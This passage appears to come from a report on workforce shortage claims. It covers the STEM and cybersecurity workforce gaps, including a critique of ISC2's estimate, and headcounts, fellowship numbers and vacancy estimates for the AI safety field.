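Salzman and colleagues also describe two cases of real scarcity. IT salaries rose 22% between 1998 and 2002, and the number of computer science graduates doubled between 1998 and 2004. In the mid-2000s, oil companies needed petroleum engineers after decades of hiring few. Starting pay rose 71% in five years, and the number of graduates more than doubled, almost entirely because more domestic students chose the subject. Raising pay solved the employers' problem within a few years.

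The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours more skilled immigration, disagreed, announcing a point-by-point rebuttal in *The U.S. STEM Workforce* (2013). Its president, Robert Atkinson (2013), objected to the use of flat pay as evidence against a shortage. He argued that programmers' pay cannot rise much even if programmers are scarce, because American companies that raise it too far lose business to foreign rivals and because programming is easy to send to India. Employers of nurses and truck drivers, he said, can absorb higher labour costs more easily.

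Competition from abroad can hold pay down, as Atkinson says, but a company that can get its programming done in India has found workers, even if it would have preferred to hire them in California. His argument works better for jobs that companies cannot move, but companies are freer to raise pay for those jobs. Others on his side cited job adverts, which in 2010 included seven computing openings for every new graduate with a relevant degree. That comparison leaves out most of the supply, because only 24% of IT workers had a four-year degree in computer science or mathematics, and many adverts were for experienced staff.

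Both sides were generalising about occupations that had little in common. Universities were clearly training more PhDs than they had professorships to fill. Based on 2012 figures, and assuming a 20-year career, an engineering professor trained about seven PhDs, only one of whom could take over the professor's job. The figure was four in biology and 1.5 in mathematics. Yet at about the same time, the Department of Defense had 800 funded posts for systems engineers and other technical staff that had been open for 90 days or more. One government contractor could not find enough American citizens with doctorates in nuclear engineering or materials science, although it needed only a dozen or so in each field.

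Government laboratories and contractors struggled to hire electrical engineers with doctorates, even though unemployment in the occupation reached 6.5% in early 2013. Private companies did not report the same difficulty, so the obstacle was probably the citizenship requirement for government work. A recruiter at another government institute had trouble hiring computer scientists because budget rules kept its salaries below those of private companies. These accounts come from interviews with a few recruiters, so they show that such shortages can exist but not how common they are.

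### The fall in computer science enrolment

Enrolment in computer and information science fell this autumn by 12.4% at American four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The decline began before this year.

The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions affordability and new limits on federal graduate loans as well as uncertainty about AI. Cost cannot explain much of the undergraduate decline, because total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6% and enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%. It may explain more at graduate level, where master's enrolment fell by 3.7% across all subjects this autumn. The number of new full-time graduate students in science,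 engineering and health had already dropped by about 10% between 2024 and 2025, according to Quinn's *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (2026).

The job market gives students a good reason to choose fields other than computing. Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures based on 2024 data put unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at 7% in computer science and 7.8% in computer engineering, compared with 5.6% for recent graduates overall (Ngo, 2026, *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*). The overall rate has since fallen to 5.2%, but 42.5% of recent graduates were in jobs that do not usually require a degree (*College graduate unemployment eases*, 2026).

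Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI became 5 percentage points less likely to find work at first, and that their initial earnings fell by 13%. *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) points out that the technology industry had begun cutting back before ChatGPT appeared, and that earnings in the most exposed subjects had already weakened. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, either over previous summers or relative to older graduates. Fairlie and Wu also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations with more exposure to AI or more remote work, and reported some evidence of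 a link with remote work.

Whether the cobweb cycle repeats depends more on how long the slump in junior hiring lasts than on what caused it. If the slump is temporary, an unusually small class will graduate around 2030, and employers will probably announce a shortage of programmers. If AI has permanently reduced demand for junior programmers, the students now turning away from the field are predicting demand well, as Ryoo and Rosen would expect.

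### What applies to AI safety

Long-range forecasts of the total number of workers needed have the worst record. An estimate that AI safety will need several thousand researchers by 2030 has the same weakness as the NSF's figure unless it states who will employ them. Claims of shortages in particular jobs have been more accurate, especially when employers raised pay, as the oil companies did, or left funded posts open for months. A report that evaluators cannot find engineers to build tests therefore deserves more trust than an estimate for the whole field.

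The warning about grants also applies to AI safety. Fellowship funding creates demand for fellows, just as research grants created demand for doctoral students, but neither creates permanent jobs. A fellow who takes a third placement because no one is hiring is much like a biologist in a third postdoc. The field also depends heavily on a few sources of money, as American science did in the 1960s, so a shortage could quickly become a surplus if donors changed their minds.

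The lag in AI safety is shorter, however, because the field has no degree of its own and someone with the right background can go through the usual programmes in a little over a year. A cobweb with a one-year lag would correct much faster than one with a four-year lag. According to a later National Academies appendix, immigration similarly shortens the cycles in engineering and makes changes in pay smaller, because it lets employers add engineers within about a year. The short lag applies more to junior researchers than to research leads, who may need a doctorate and several years of practice. The field could therefore have too many juniors before it has enough leads to supervise them.

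AI safety is also a small field, with only a few thousand people. Nearly 700,000 people started an IT job in the United States in 2011, and 1% of that number would be more than the whole field. A 12% fall in computer science enrolment is therefore unlikely to leave AI safety short of programmers, and poor prospects elsewhere may send it more applicants. If the field is short of able people, the ability it lacks must be much rarer than a technical education. Official statistics will not settle whether there is a shortage, because they have no category for safety researchers and one lab's hiring could change the averages in such a small field.

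More students chose petroleum engineering when the pay went up. People enter AI safety partly because they are worried about AI, so the number of applicants can jump after a frightening news story even if salaries stay the same. A rush of applicants is therefore weaker evidence of good pay or plentiful jobs than it was in engineering.

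## How the cybersecurity workforce gap was estimated

Cybersecurity has the best-known shortage figure of any occupation close to AI evaluation. In 2024 ISC2, a membership and certification body for security professionals, estimated that the world had about 5.5 million of these workers and needed 4.8 million more. Computer Weekly's *Cyber workforce must almost double to meet global talent need* reported that the workforce had to grow by 87%. A year later, ISC2 stopped publishing the estimate.

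### From a survey to 4.8 million

ISC2 first had to estimate how many people work in security worldwide, because nobody counts them. It ran an online survey of 15,852 people responsible for security at their workplaces. According to its methodology page (ISC2, 2024), the estimate started with the United States, where the data are best. ISC2 combined survey answers about the number of security staff with official counts of American businesses of each size. It also adjusted outside estimates, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for security analysts, and extended its own figures from earlier years. It then used the American result as the baseline for other countries, most of which had no reliable outside estimates. The worldwide total came to 5,468,173 people. Many of them probably do other work too, since a third of the respondents spent less than half their week on security.

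The gap comes from a short formula:

gap = (D − W) − (E − L)

D is the number of security jobs organisations would like to have over the next year, and W is the number of current workers. E is the number of people who will enter the field in the next 12 months, and L is the number who will leave it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100,000 security workers and its organisations would like 150,000. If 12,000 people will enter the field and 5,000 will leave, the gap is 50,000 minus 7,000, or 43,000. If employers then run short of money and lay off 10,000 people, but still think they need 150,000, the gap rises to 53,000 with the same numbers entering and leaving. The formula includes neither pay nor the number of funded vacancies.

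ISC2 explains in an appendix to *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) that cutbacks do not affect the gap, because organisations need the same number of workers "regardless of whether or not those organizations currently have the funds" to hire them. The gap of 4.8 million workers is therefore an estimate of need, based on the judgement of the survey's respondents. About half of them helped to make hiring decisions, and a quarter had no influence on hiring. People who run security know their organisation's weak points best, but managers in any department are likely to say they need more staff.

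The wording also allows different answers. The formula refers to jobs that organisations "would like", but elsewhere ISC2 refers to the number they need to secure themselves properly. A manager might like two more people next year but believe that proper security would take ten.

The figure of 87% compares a gap that includes China and India with a workforce estimate that omits them for lack of reliable data. The country tables in ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) list shortages of 2.05 million people in China and 1.07 million in India, about two-thirds of the total gap. Without them, the gap is 1.64 million, or 30% of the workforce in the remaining countries. China and India also account for about four-fifths of the gap's growth since 2023, although only about 7% of the respondents worked there.

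Other organisations have produced very different numbers. BCG, a consultancy, estimated in 2024 that the world had 7.1 million security workers and 2.8 million unfilled jobs. Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs*, listed four figures between 2.8 million and 4.8 million and concluded that "no one knows the exact number", but took them as evidence of "a lot of openings". ISC2 had said explicitly that its gap was not an estimate of job openings. NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, noted in its *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024) that earlier estimates used a mixture of methods and definitions, and proposed giving a lower and an upper bound instead.

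### Budget cuts, and a year without a gap

The survey behind the 4.8 million estimate also found that employers were cutting back. A quarter of respondents reported layoffs in their security departments, 37% reported budget cuts and 38% hiring freezes. The workforce grew by only 0.1%, down from 8.7% the year before, and in North America it shrank by 2.7%. When ISC2 asked for the main cause of staff shortages, 39% of respondents named lack of budget, which replaced lack of talent as the most common answer.

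These findings do not contradict an estimate of need, but they rule out the usual reading that millions of jobs were waiting for anyone who trained. Many of the extra workers counted in the gap would have found no funded post. Since 62% of hiring managers had open roles, there may have been a real shortage of some kinds of staff, but the size of the gap doesn't show how large that shortage was.

In 2025 ISC2 surveyed a record 16,029 people but, for the first time according to MeriTalk, didn't publish an estimate of the workforce gap. *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (ISC2, 2025) says in a research note that the estimate was left out because respondents now considered critical skills a more important need than extra people. That can't be the whole explanation, because 64% of respondents had already said in 2024 that missing skills could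 do more harm than missing staff, and ISC2 still published an estimate that year.

Some 95% of respondents said their team lacked at least one skill, but that is probably true of most teams in any fast-changing field. The share reporting critical or significant needs, which rose from 44% to 59%, is more informative. Asked about the causes, 30% said they could not find people with the right skills, 29% lacked the budget to hire enough people, and 10% could find suitable people but not afford them. Respondents evidently saw three of the four explanations at work in the same occupation: scarce ability, too few funded posts and low pay.

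Employers mostly responded in ways that cost little. About 28% gave staff time to study during working hours, 25% encouraged them to use free training from software vendors, and 24% paid for internal training. A quarter of respondents said that underqualified or inexperienced people had ended up in security roles, much as untrained teachers once taught mathematics in American schools. Pay rose by less than 10% for 57% of respondents and did not rise at all for another 20%. These figures don't show whether pay rose relative to other occupations, but employers do not seem to have been competing hard for staff.

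No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December. In October ISC2 announced a coalition of employers, standards bodies and others to work out how AI is changing security jobs. Its chief executive, Scott Beale, told Poireault (2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*) that banks and hospitals still describe the same jobs very differently. Poireault also reports that Beale is uncertain about hiring needs where AI and security overlap. If employers can't yet agree on what the jobs are, an estimate of how many people they lack would be hard to interpret.

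### Counting job adverts

CyberSeek, an American project, bases its estimate on job adverts. NICE, a government programme for cybersecurity education, runs it with Lightcast, a labour-market data company, and CompTIA, which sells IT training and certificates. In Lightcast's *US Cybersecurity Worker Shortfall Reaches 466,000, CyberSeek™ Data Reveals* (2023), the partners reported 663,434 adverts over 12 months, a workforce of 1.1 million and a supply-demand ratio of 69%.

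Lightcast explained the ratio as 69 workers for every 100 job openings. That cannot be literally right, because there were 1.1 million workers and 466,000 adverts. The numbers fit better if the 100 includes filled jobs, since 1.1 million divided by the sum of filled jobs and adverts is about 70%. CyberSeek's *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map* describes the ratio in roughly this way, as the share of employers' demand for workers that the available workers could meet.

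The figures have changed quickly. The table combines figures from Lightcast, CyberSeek, CompTIA, NIST and Inside Cybersecurity, as well as from Lightcast's *New Cyberseek data demystifies cybersecurity careers* and CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025).

| Twelve months to | US job adverts | Supply-demand ratio |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 313,735 | |
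| September 2021 | 597,767 | 68% |
| April 2022 | 714,548 | |
| April 2023 | 663,434 | 69% |
| August 2023 | 572,392 | 72% |
| January 2024 | | 83% |
| April 2024 | about 457,000 | |
| April 2025 | 514,359 | 74% |

An advert is better evidence of demand than a stated wish for more staff, because the employer has acted on it. But a year's total of adverts is larger than the number of jobs unfilled at any one time. If each advert stayed up for two months, 663,434 adverts a year would mean about 110,000 open at once. And if a fifth of the 1.1 million workers changed employers each year, replacing them could produce 220,000 adverts without any new posts. CyberSeek also counts related technical jobs that require a lot of security knowledge. Its finding that employers take 21% longer to fill security jobs is more direct evidence that hiring is difficult.

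For the United States, the two methods nearly agreed in 2023, when ISC2 put the gap at 483,000 and CyberSeek put it at 466,000. Employers then advertised fewer jobs, and CyberSeek's supply-to-demand ratio rose to 83%. With a workforce still at 1.1 million, that would mean a gap of about 225,000. Nobody could have trained 240,000 security workers in nine months, so most of the improvement in the ratio must have come from weaker demand. ISC2's estimate is based on need, so it could not capture that change, and it rose to 504,000.

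### RAND's advice to wait

Long before the 4.8 million estimate, the research organisation RAND studied whether the American government should address the shortage. In *Hackers Wanted*, Libicki, Senty and Pollak (2014) reviewed earlier studies, interviewed managers and educators, and applied labour economics. They agreed that demand had jumped and that the country had too few security professionals. But they expected better pay and more places on courses to attract enough people eventually, with help from existing government programmes.

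RAND's researchers argued against doing much more because security professionals take years to reach their potential, so a crash programme begun in 2014 would have had little effect for five to ten years. By then, new technology and safer systems might have reduced demand, leaving too many people with narrow training who could have been more useful elsewhere. This would have repeated the cycle seen in engineering. In Dark Reading's *Ending Cybersecurity Labor Shortage Will Take Time*, they also suggested trying to reduce the demand for security staff instead of only increasing the supply.

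Libicki and colleagues recommended that federal agencies be free to ignore civil service rules that stopped them hiring good candidates, and that better tests of aptitude for the work be developed. They also found that large organisations could often meet their needs by retraining their own staff, but still struggled to recruit or keep the very best people.

The American cybersecurity workforce grew by more than half, from about 715,000 in 2018 to 1.1 million in 2023, by CyberSeek's count. But demand did not ease as RAND had thought it might. The number of job adverts more than doubled between 2018 and 2022, so employers kept complaining of a shortage while the market was supposed to be catching up. This looks like Arrow and Capron's dynamic shortage, with demand growing even faster than supply. It isn't a clean test of leaving things to the market, because government training programmes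 continued.

The market has since weakened, at least in the United States. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), by the staffing firm CyberSN, counted 235,786 adverts in the first nine months of 2026, 26% fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest number in its four years of data. Zorz (2026) points out in *The cyber talent shortage?* that 2025 was unusually strong and that the fall from 2024 is only about 4%. The trend may be different elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* reported that demand across the G7 countries grew by 9.5% in the six months to March 2026.

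RAND's warning about oversupply has also started to look reasonable. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 28% of security professionals had considered changing careers because of the job market, and 16% regretted entering the field.

### Experienced staff wanted

Beginners struggled to find security jobs even when employers were complaining most about shortages. According to NIST, fewer than 9,000 of the openings that CyberSeek's career tool sorted by level in 2020–21 were for entry-level specialists, compared with almost 28,000 for mid-level analysts and more than 61,000 for advanced engineers. In CyberSN's count for 2026, 9.5% of adverts were for entry-level jobs. The share was 24% in governance, risk and compliance, where staff deal with auditors and regulators, but only 7% in defence, the largest category.

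The difference may be growing. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) describes a report by the AI Workforce Consortium on the G7 countries, in which senior roles grew by 65% and junior ones by 5.9%. The consortium calls this the "experience paradox", because employers now want advanced AI skills even in beginners. In a survey by the technology company Cisco, 49% said that practical experience with AI agents was hard to find in junior candidates, though the technology is so new that few people could have had much of it.

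Certificates can shut beginners out in the same way. ISC2's best-known certificate, the CISSP, normally requires five years of paid security work, so an employer that insists on it rules out everyone new to the field. ISC2 tells employers not to expect "unachievable years of experience" and certificates in subjects that only recently became important.

Employers can be short of staff while beginners are short of jobs, because the employers are looking for different workers. Someone new to security has often spent years in another part of IT. In the 2025 survey, 56% of security professionals had come from IT, 10% from a cybersecurity education and only 3% from an internship or apprenticeship. Among respondents to the 2024 survey who had joined the profession within the past year, 35% were aged 39 to 49, up from 18% in 2022. Younger people enter by more varied routes, but a student who takes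 a security course because of the 4.8 million figure may still end up competing with mid-career network engineers.

Employers understandably prefer the engineer. A beginner takes up the time of the experienced colleagues the employer is short of, and may leave for better pay once trained. A quarter of respondents in 2025 said they lacked the time or resources to train security staff, and 23% said keeping people with sought-after skills was a problem. Each employer therefore does better by hiring someone another company has trained. If they all do this, nobody produces the experienced staff they will want in five years. In 2024, 31% of respondents had no entry-level staff on their security teams.

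The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Insights on Entry-Level Cyber Workforce Preparedness* reports that employers also have trouble finding candidates who combine technical knowledge with real-world experience and communication skills. In the same research, 85% of security decision-makers said most students were unprepared for a security job straight out of high school. High school is little preparation for a technical profession, however, and employers were generally happy with the beginners they did hire. Poor training and selection are therefore more likely explanations than a lack of ability among young people.

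### Needs that nobody funds

ISC2 and others who defend its estimate of the gap can reply that attackers do not care whether a company has budgeted for a post. A hospital with two security staff and work for six is exposed, even if its finance director has approved only two jobs. On this view, a measure based on vacancies hides the shortage whenever employers cut their budgets, which may be when the danger is greatest.

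ISC2 has some evidence that the unmet need does harm. In 2024, 22% of organisations with critical or significant skills gaps had suffered a serious breach in the past year, nearly twice the rate for organisations with no gaps. The comparison relies on self-reports, and fewer than half of respondents were willing to discuss breaches. Some may also have noticed their skills gaps only because of a breach. A skills gap also doesn't always mean an organisation needs more staff, since it may be able to train someone it already employs.

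If the relationship is causal, though, hiring should often pay for itself. ISC2 cites an estimate of $4.88 million for the average cost of a breach. Cutting the yearly risk from 22% to 11% would save about $540,000 a year on average, enough to employ several people. Companies that still do not hire may doubt that extra staff would reduce the risk that much. Or they may hire too few because, as in AI safety, much of the benefit goes to others, such as customers whose data attackers would otherwise steal.

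The defenders are right that an unfunded need can be real, but training more people won't meet it. Employers need a reason to pay for the posts. Legal liability might provide one. In 2025, 76% of respondents thought organisations should be held accountable for breaches that follow cuts to security staff.

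## Counts of staff, vacancies and trainees

Nobody surveys AI safety employers on the scale of ISC2's cybersecurity survey. In the fullest public headcount, from September 2025, one person estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). About 600 did technical work, and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. The same person's estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical work.

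### Who is in the headcount

The compiler used Google and an AI research assistant to search for organisations, then made an informed guess at each one's headcount from its staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The technical list has 70 entries, with an average of nine people each. Dedicated evaluators had about 100 technical staff: 50 at UK AISI, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. If one of them decided to hire ten more engineers, demand for technical staff at evaluators would rise by about a tenth.

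Readers soon objected that the list really covers people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It leaves out academics who work on the same problems in ordinary machine-learning groups, and many Chinese institutes. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. Some policy entries are too high. The list counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre for AI ethics and governance, but one of its staff said that perhaps a quarter of the work there concerns the risks of very advanced AI. The 600 technical staff also include people who run training programmes, such as 20 at MATS.

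The counts differ most for the frontier labs. The list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus ten governance staff each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Six months later, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the industry's safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives Olson's total as roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI.

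OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 175 safety staff in six months, so most of the difference must come from how each count defines safety staff. The 2025 compiler looked for teams working full-time on technical safety and estimated their size from their research. Mentat complains that Olson's total has no clear definition. Replacing the list's lab figures with Olson's would raise the estimate for the whole field from about 1,100 people to nearly 1,400.

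### How fast the field has grown

The compiler also fitted a curve to the years 2010 to 2025, and found that the number of technical staff had grown by 21% a year and the number of technical organisations by 24%. The figure for staff is probably too low, because the calculation uses each organisation's present staff count for every year since it opened, which leaves out hiring at existing organisations. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, and a group that grew from one person to ten is counted as ten throughout.

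Comparing the two headcounts directly gives growth of 26% a year for technical staff and 40% for the whole field. The 2025 search found organisations that the 2022 search had missed, which exaggerates the growth. But the 2022 total included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, and the 2025 total has no such entry, which has the opposite effect.

One reader noticed that the 2025 count also raised the estimates for earlier years. The reader inferred from the size of these revisions that the true number of technical staff in 2025 might be 50 to 100% higher than estimated, or 900 to 1,200. The change in method caused part of the revisions, so 1,200 is probably too high.

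There doesn't seem to be a full count for 2026. If the number of technical staff grew from 600 by between 21% and 40%, it would have reached roughly 730 to 840 by September.

### More than 2,000 fellows a year

According to an estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships this year, and several hundred more will finish policy fellowships. This is far more than the 730 to 840 technical staff, but the gap doesn't measure a surplus of researchers, because the staff figure is a total and the fellowship figure covers one year. Employers hire only to expand or to replace people who leave, so there are fewer openings each year than staff. There are also fewer job-seekers than fellowships, because many people do several.

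*Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (ERA, 2026) lists one fellow who had a doctorate in AI alignment and had already completed two technical fellowships, LASR and MATS. Adding up each programme's graduates would count this person three times, or twice in a count for 2026 alone if one of the earlier fellowships was also that year.

Programmes also differ in whom they train. cleverhack's directory lists courses, policy tracks and research placements. Recent additions include a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders and a fellowship for senior security professionals. Some of these people already have careers to return to. It can also be unclear when a trainee has finished, since most MATS fellows stay on for an extension of at least six months.

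MATS accounts for only a small part of the total. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, each round has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS is moving to three rounds a year, which would mean about 360 fellows a year at that size. Most of the rest must therefore come from smaller programmes, including some part-time and unpaid ones.

A rough calculation shows how much these uncertainties matter. Employers in a field with N staff that grows at a rate g and loses a share q of its staff each year fill N(g + q) posts a year. The table uses the lowest and highest estimates above, but the values for q and the number of fellowships per person are invented.

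| | Fewest candidates per opening | Most candidates per opening |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 1,200 | 600 |
| Yearly growth | 40% | 21% |
| Yearly leavers | 10% | 10% |
| Openings a year | 600 | 186 |
| Fellowships finished a year | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Fellowships per person | 3 | 1 |
| People finishing training a year | 667 | 2,500 |
| People per opening | 1.1 | 13 |

With 1.1 people per opening, nearly every fellow could get a job, while with 13 most would have to leave the field. The calculation also leaves out fellows who return to university, which reduces competition, and experienced engineers who apply without doing a fellowship, which increases it.

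### LinkedIn's 91%

Vacancies related to AI safety rose by 91% in 12 months, according to LinkedIn figures reported on 1 October by the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA in *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, described the trend at the company's Talent Connect conference. The rise wasn't part of a general hiring boom. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) reported that American job openings had fallen to a five-month low of 7.08 million in August.

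The percentage comes without a number of vacancies, so it could mean a rise from 500 to 955 or from 10,000 to 19,100. The category is also much broader than AI safety research. InternetUA's examples include an Anthropic analyst who enforces safety rules in areas such as child protection, a Google strategist for child and family safety policy, and a programme manager for integrity and compliance at Meta. Social media companies employed people in similar jobs long before ChatGPT. A fellow who has spent a year studying how language models work internally isn't an obvious candidate for these jobs.

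Some jobs are harder to classify. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, July 2026) describes Anthropic's recruitment of analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These analysts work to prevent serious harm from AI, but their expertise is in weapons and misuse, so a shortage of them would be weak evidence about the supply of alignment researchers.

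A better measure would start with a definition. CSET, for example, defines AI development as work that needs specialist knowledge and contributes directly to building AI systems. It trained a classifier to identify such jobs and found about 1.6 million in American adverts from January 2010 to February 2026. A similar classifier could separate safety research from content policy, although many adverts for safety engineers may look like those for other engineers.

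### The 80,000 Hours job board

The 80,000 Hours job board is narrower, because its staff list only jobs they think could help someone build a career in reducing the largest risks from AI. The board posted an average of 63 AI jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, a rise of 67% (80,000 Hours, *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, 2025). The monthly number levelled off during 2024 and reached a record in January 2025.

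Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed the board's AI safety and security adverts from March 2023 to March 2026. If her data and the earlier averages cover the same kinds of jobs, about 1,800 of the 3,654 adverts appeared after the end of 2024, or about 125 a month, a fifth more than in 2024. Adverts therefore grew much more slowly on this board than on LinkedIn, though the periods differ.

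80,000 Hours says it has become better at finding jobs over the years, which accounts for some of the board's growth. It also changed its rules in July, according to *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), removing mid-career and senior jobs unrelated to transformative AI and slightly relaxing its criteria for early-career ones. The new rules will have raised AI's share of the board even if employers' hiring did not change.

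In Zurek's data, 43% of adverts required research skills, 24% policy skills, 21% software engineering and 19% information security. At the labs, information security was the most common requirement, appearing in 49% of 645 adverts, compared with 37% for research. Much of the labs' demand on this job board, which is for work that reduces AI risk, is therefore for people who can protect their systems and model weights, and research fellowships rarely teach those skills.

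Over three years, the board carried 1,571 adverts for jobs needing research skills, or about 520 a year. This figure is fairer to compare with the 2,000 to 2,500 fellowships than the headcount is, because both are yearly counts. There still seem to be several finished fellowships for each research advert. But 414 of the adverts were for jobs that also needed policy skills, one advert can lead to several hires, and employers fill some jobs without advertising. Zurek's count also includes repeated adverts and general invitations to express interest, though she doubts they affect the results much.

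### How many jobs are open at once

Conor Barnes reported in September 2025 that the 80,000 Hours job board had more than 300 AI safety jobs (*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). A smaller board, AI Safety Careers' *AI Safety Jobs*, lists 237. The two boards probably carry many of the same adverts, so their totals can't simply be added together.

The board lists 300 jobs and adds 125 a month, so the average advert stays up for 2.4 months (300 ÷ 125). That would be unremarkable for specialist jobs, but it isn't quite the time taken to fill a post, because an advert usually comes down when applications close, even if the employer then rejects everyone.

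Adverts can also stay up for years. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), which tracks the company's job board, found in August that OpenAI's advert for a researcher in robustness and safety training had been open for 3.2 years and one for an alignment researcher for two years. FirstIn suggests that such posts have a high bar or poor pay, or that candidates keep turning them down. But OpenAI may instead be using one advert to hire many people. Eight of its ten oldest adverts were for other work, such as data engineering, so safety adverts are not the only ones that stay up for a long time.

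AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. It took adverts directly from employers' hiring systems, so the count doesn't depend on what a job board's editors chose to list. Of the 69 jobs, 46% had senior titles, such as director or chief of staff, and only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers.

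The second figure counts a job as open to beginners only if the title includes a word such as "junior" or "fellow", or the advert asks for no more than two years' experience. But 58 of the 69 adverts gave no minimum, and some of those employers may consider beginners. 80,000 Hours found that jobs for people with one to four years' experience were among the most common on its board in 2023 and 2024. It had few jobs for complete beginners or senior people, though employers often told its staff that they wanted more senior hires than they advertised for. Both sources suggest that someone with no experience will find few openings, but they differ on how much experience is enough.

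### Are 300 to 800 posts unfilled?

Longterm Wiki, an online reference work about AI risk, puts the number of unfilled posts in AI safety at 300 to 800. Establishing that number would require knowing how many posts employers have funded and how many people are in them. There is no public count of funded posts, and estimates of the number of people in them could be wrong by several hundred, which is as large as the supposed gap.

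Combined with the 2025 headcount, the figure implies that employers had money for 1,400 to 1,900 staff but had hired only 1,100, leaving 21% to 42% of posts vacant. By comparison, American hospitals were complaining of a serious nursing shortage when 8.1% of their nursing posts were vacant.

The lower end is close to the 300 jobs on the 80,000 Hours board. But employers would fill many of those through normal hiring, and only about 130 were for research if they had the usual mix of skills. None of the counts of open jobs comes near 800. With 125 new adverts a month, the board would have 800 at once only if each stayed up for more than six months on average. Employers do fill some jobs privately, but to reach 800 there would need to be another 500 funded vacancies that never appeared on the board.

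Scaling up the Snapshot's count would give a similar number. Its eight organisations have 69 openings, or about nine each. At that rate, the 115 technical and policy entries in the 2025 headcount would have almost 1,000. But the eight are a poor sample, because organisations with a public hiring system are probably larger than most and more likely to be expanding. The average organisation on the technical list has nine staff, and few groups of nine are trying to double in size.

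The figure of 300 to 800 therefore has no support as a count of vacancies. It may be a reasonable opinion about how many more people the field could use, which would make it a need-based gap like ISC2's.

### What the numbers imply for the four explanations

Employers roughly doubled their technical staff in three years, so they must have found new people they considered good enough. This is evidence against the simplest version of the first explanation, that hardly anyone else can do the work. The headcounts don't separate research leads from junior staff, so research leads could still be scarce.

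If a lack of funded posts were the only problem, employers would have few vacancies and fill them quickly. A few hundred adverts is a lot for a field of this size, but if the average one stays up for only ten weeks, most employers may be hiring without much trouble. The lack of money or managers may mainly affect beginners, who have the fewest openings and the most new competitors.

If low pay is causing vacancies, nonprofits and government institutes should have more of them than the labs. Zurek found 645 adverts from labs, 440 from nonprofits and 386 from public institutions. But the labs have far more staff, and more than half of the adverts fell outside these groups and universities. A proper test would compare the share of funded posts each kind of employer failed to fill and the pay it offered.

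Counts cannot show whether training or selection is failing, because they do not distinguish applicants who were wrongly rejected from those who were rightly rejected.

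## What employers report: too few people who can supervise

Headcounts don't separate research leads from recent fellows, so most of the evidence on which group is scarce comes from asking employers. MATS, the best-known fellowship programme, has asked them twice. The second time, employers said that plenty of talented juniors were entering the field but too few senior researchers were available to supervise them.

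### Two rounds of interviews

In 2024 yams, Jones and colleagues reported in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* what MATS had learned from 31 interviews that winter and spring. The interviews lasted between 30 minutes and two hours, and the interviewees, all anonymous, included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The paper presents a "distilled consensus" and rarely gives the number of people who held a view, so a reader can't tell whether a finding comes from 25 interviews or five.

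For the second round, in the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, then analysed the interviews and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and calls the result a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study". Fewer of the interviews covered policy and governance, so the findings on those topics are weaker.

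MATS has an interest in the answers, because it trains people whom these employers might hire, and the second report ends with an appeal for donations. Employers lose nothing by telling an interviewer that good people are hard to find, and they may attract better applicants by saying so. But MATS trains early-career researchers, so it would have gained more from hearing that juniors were scarce, which makes the main finding somewhat more believable. The proposed remedies suit MATS better, since a training programme could carry out most of them.

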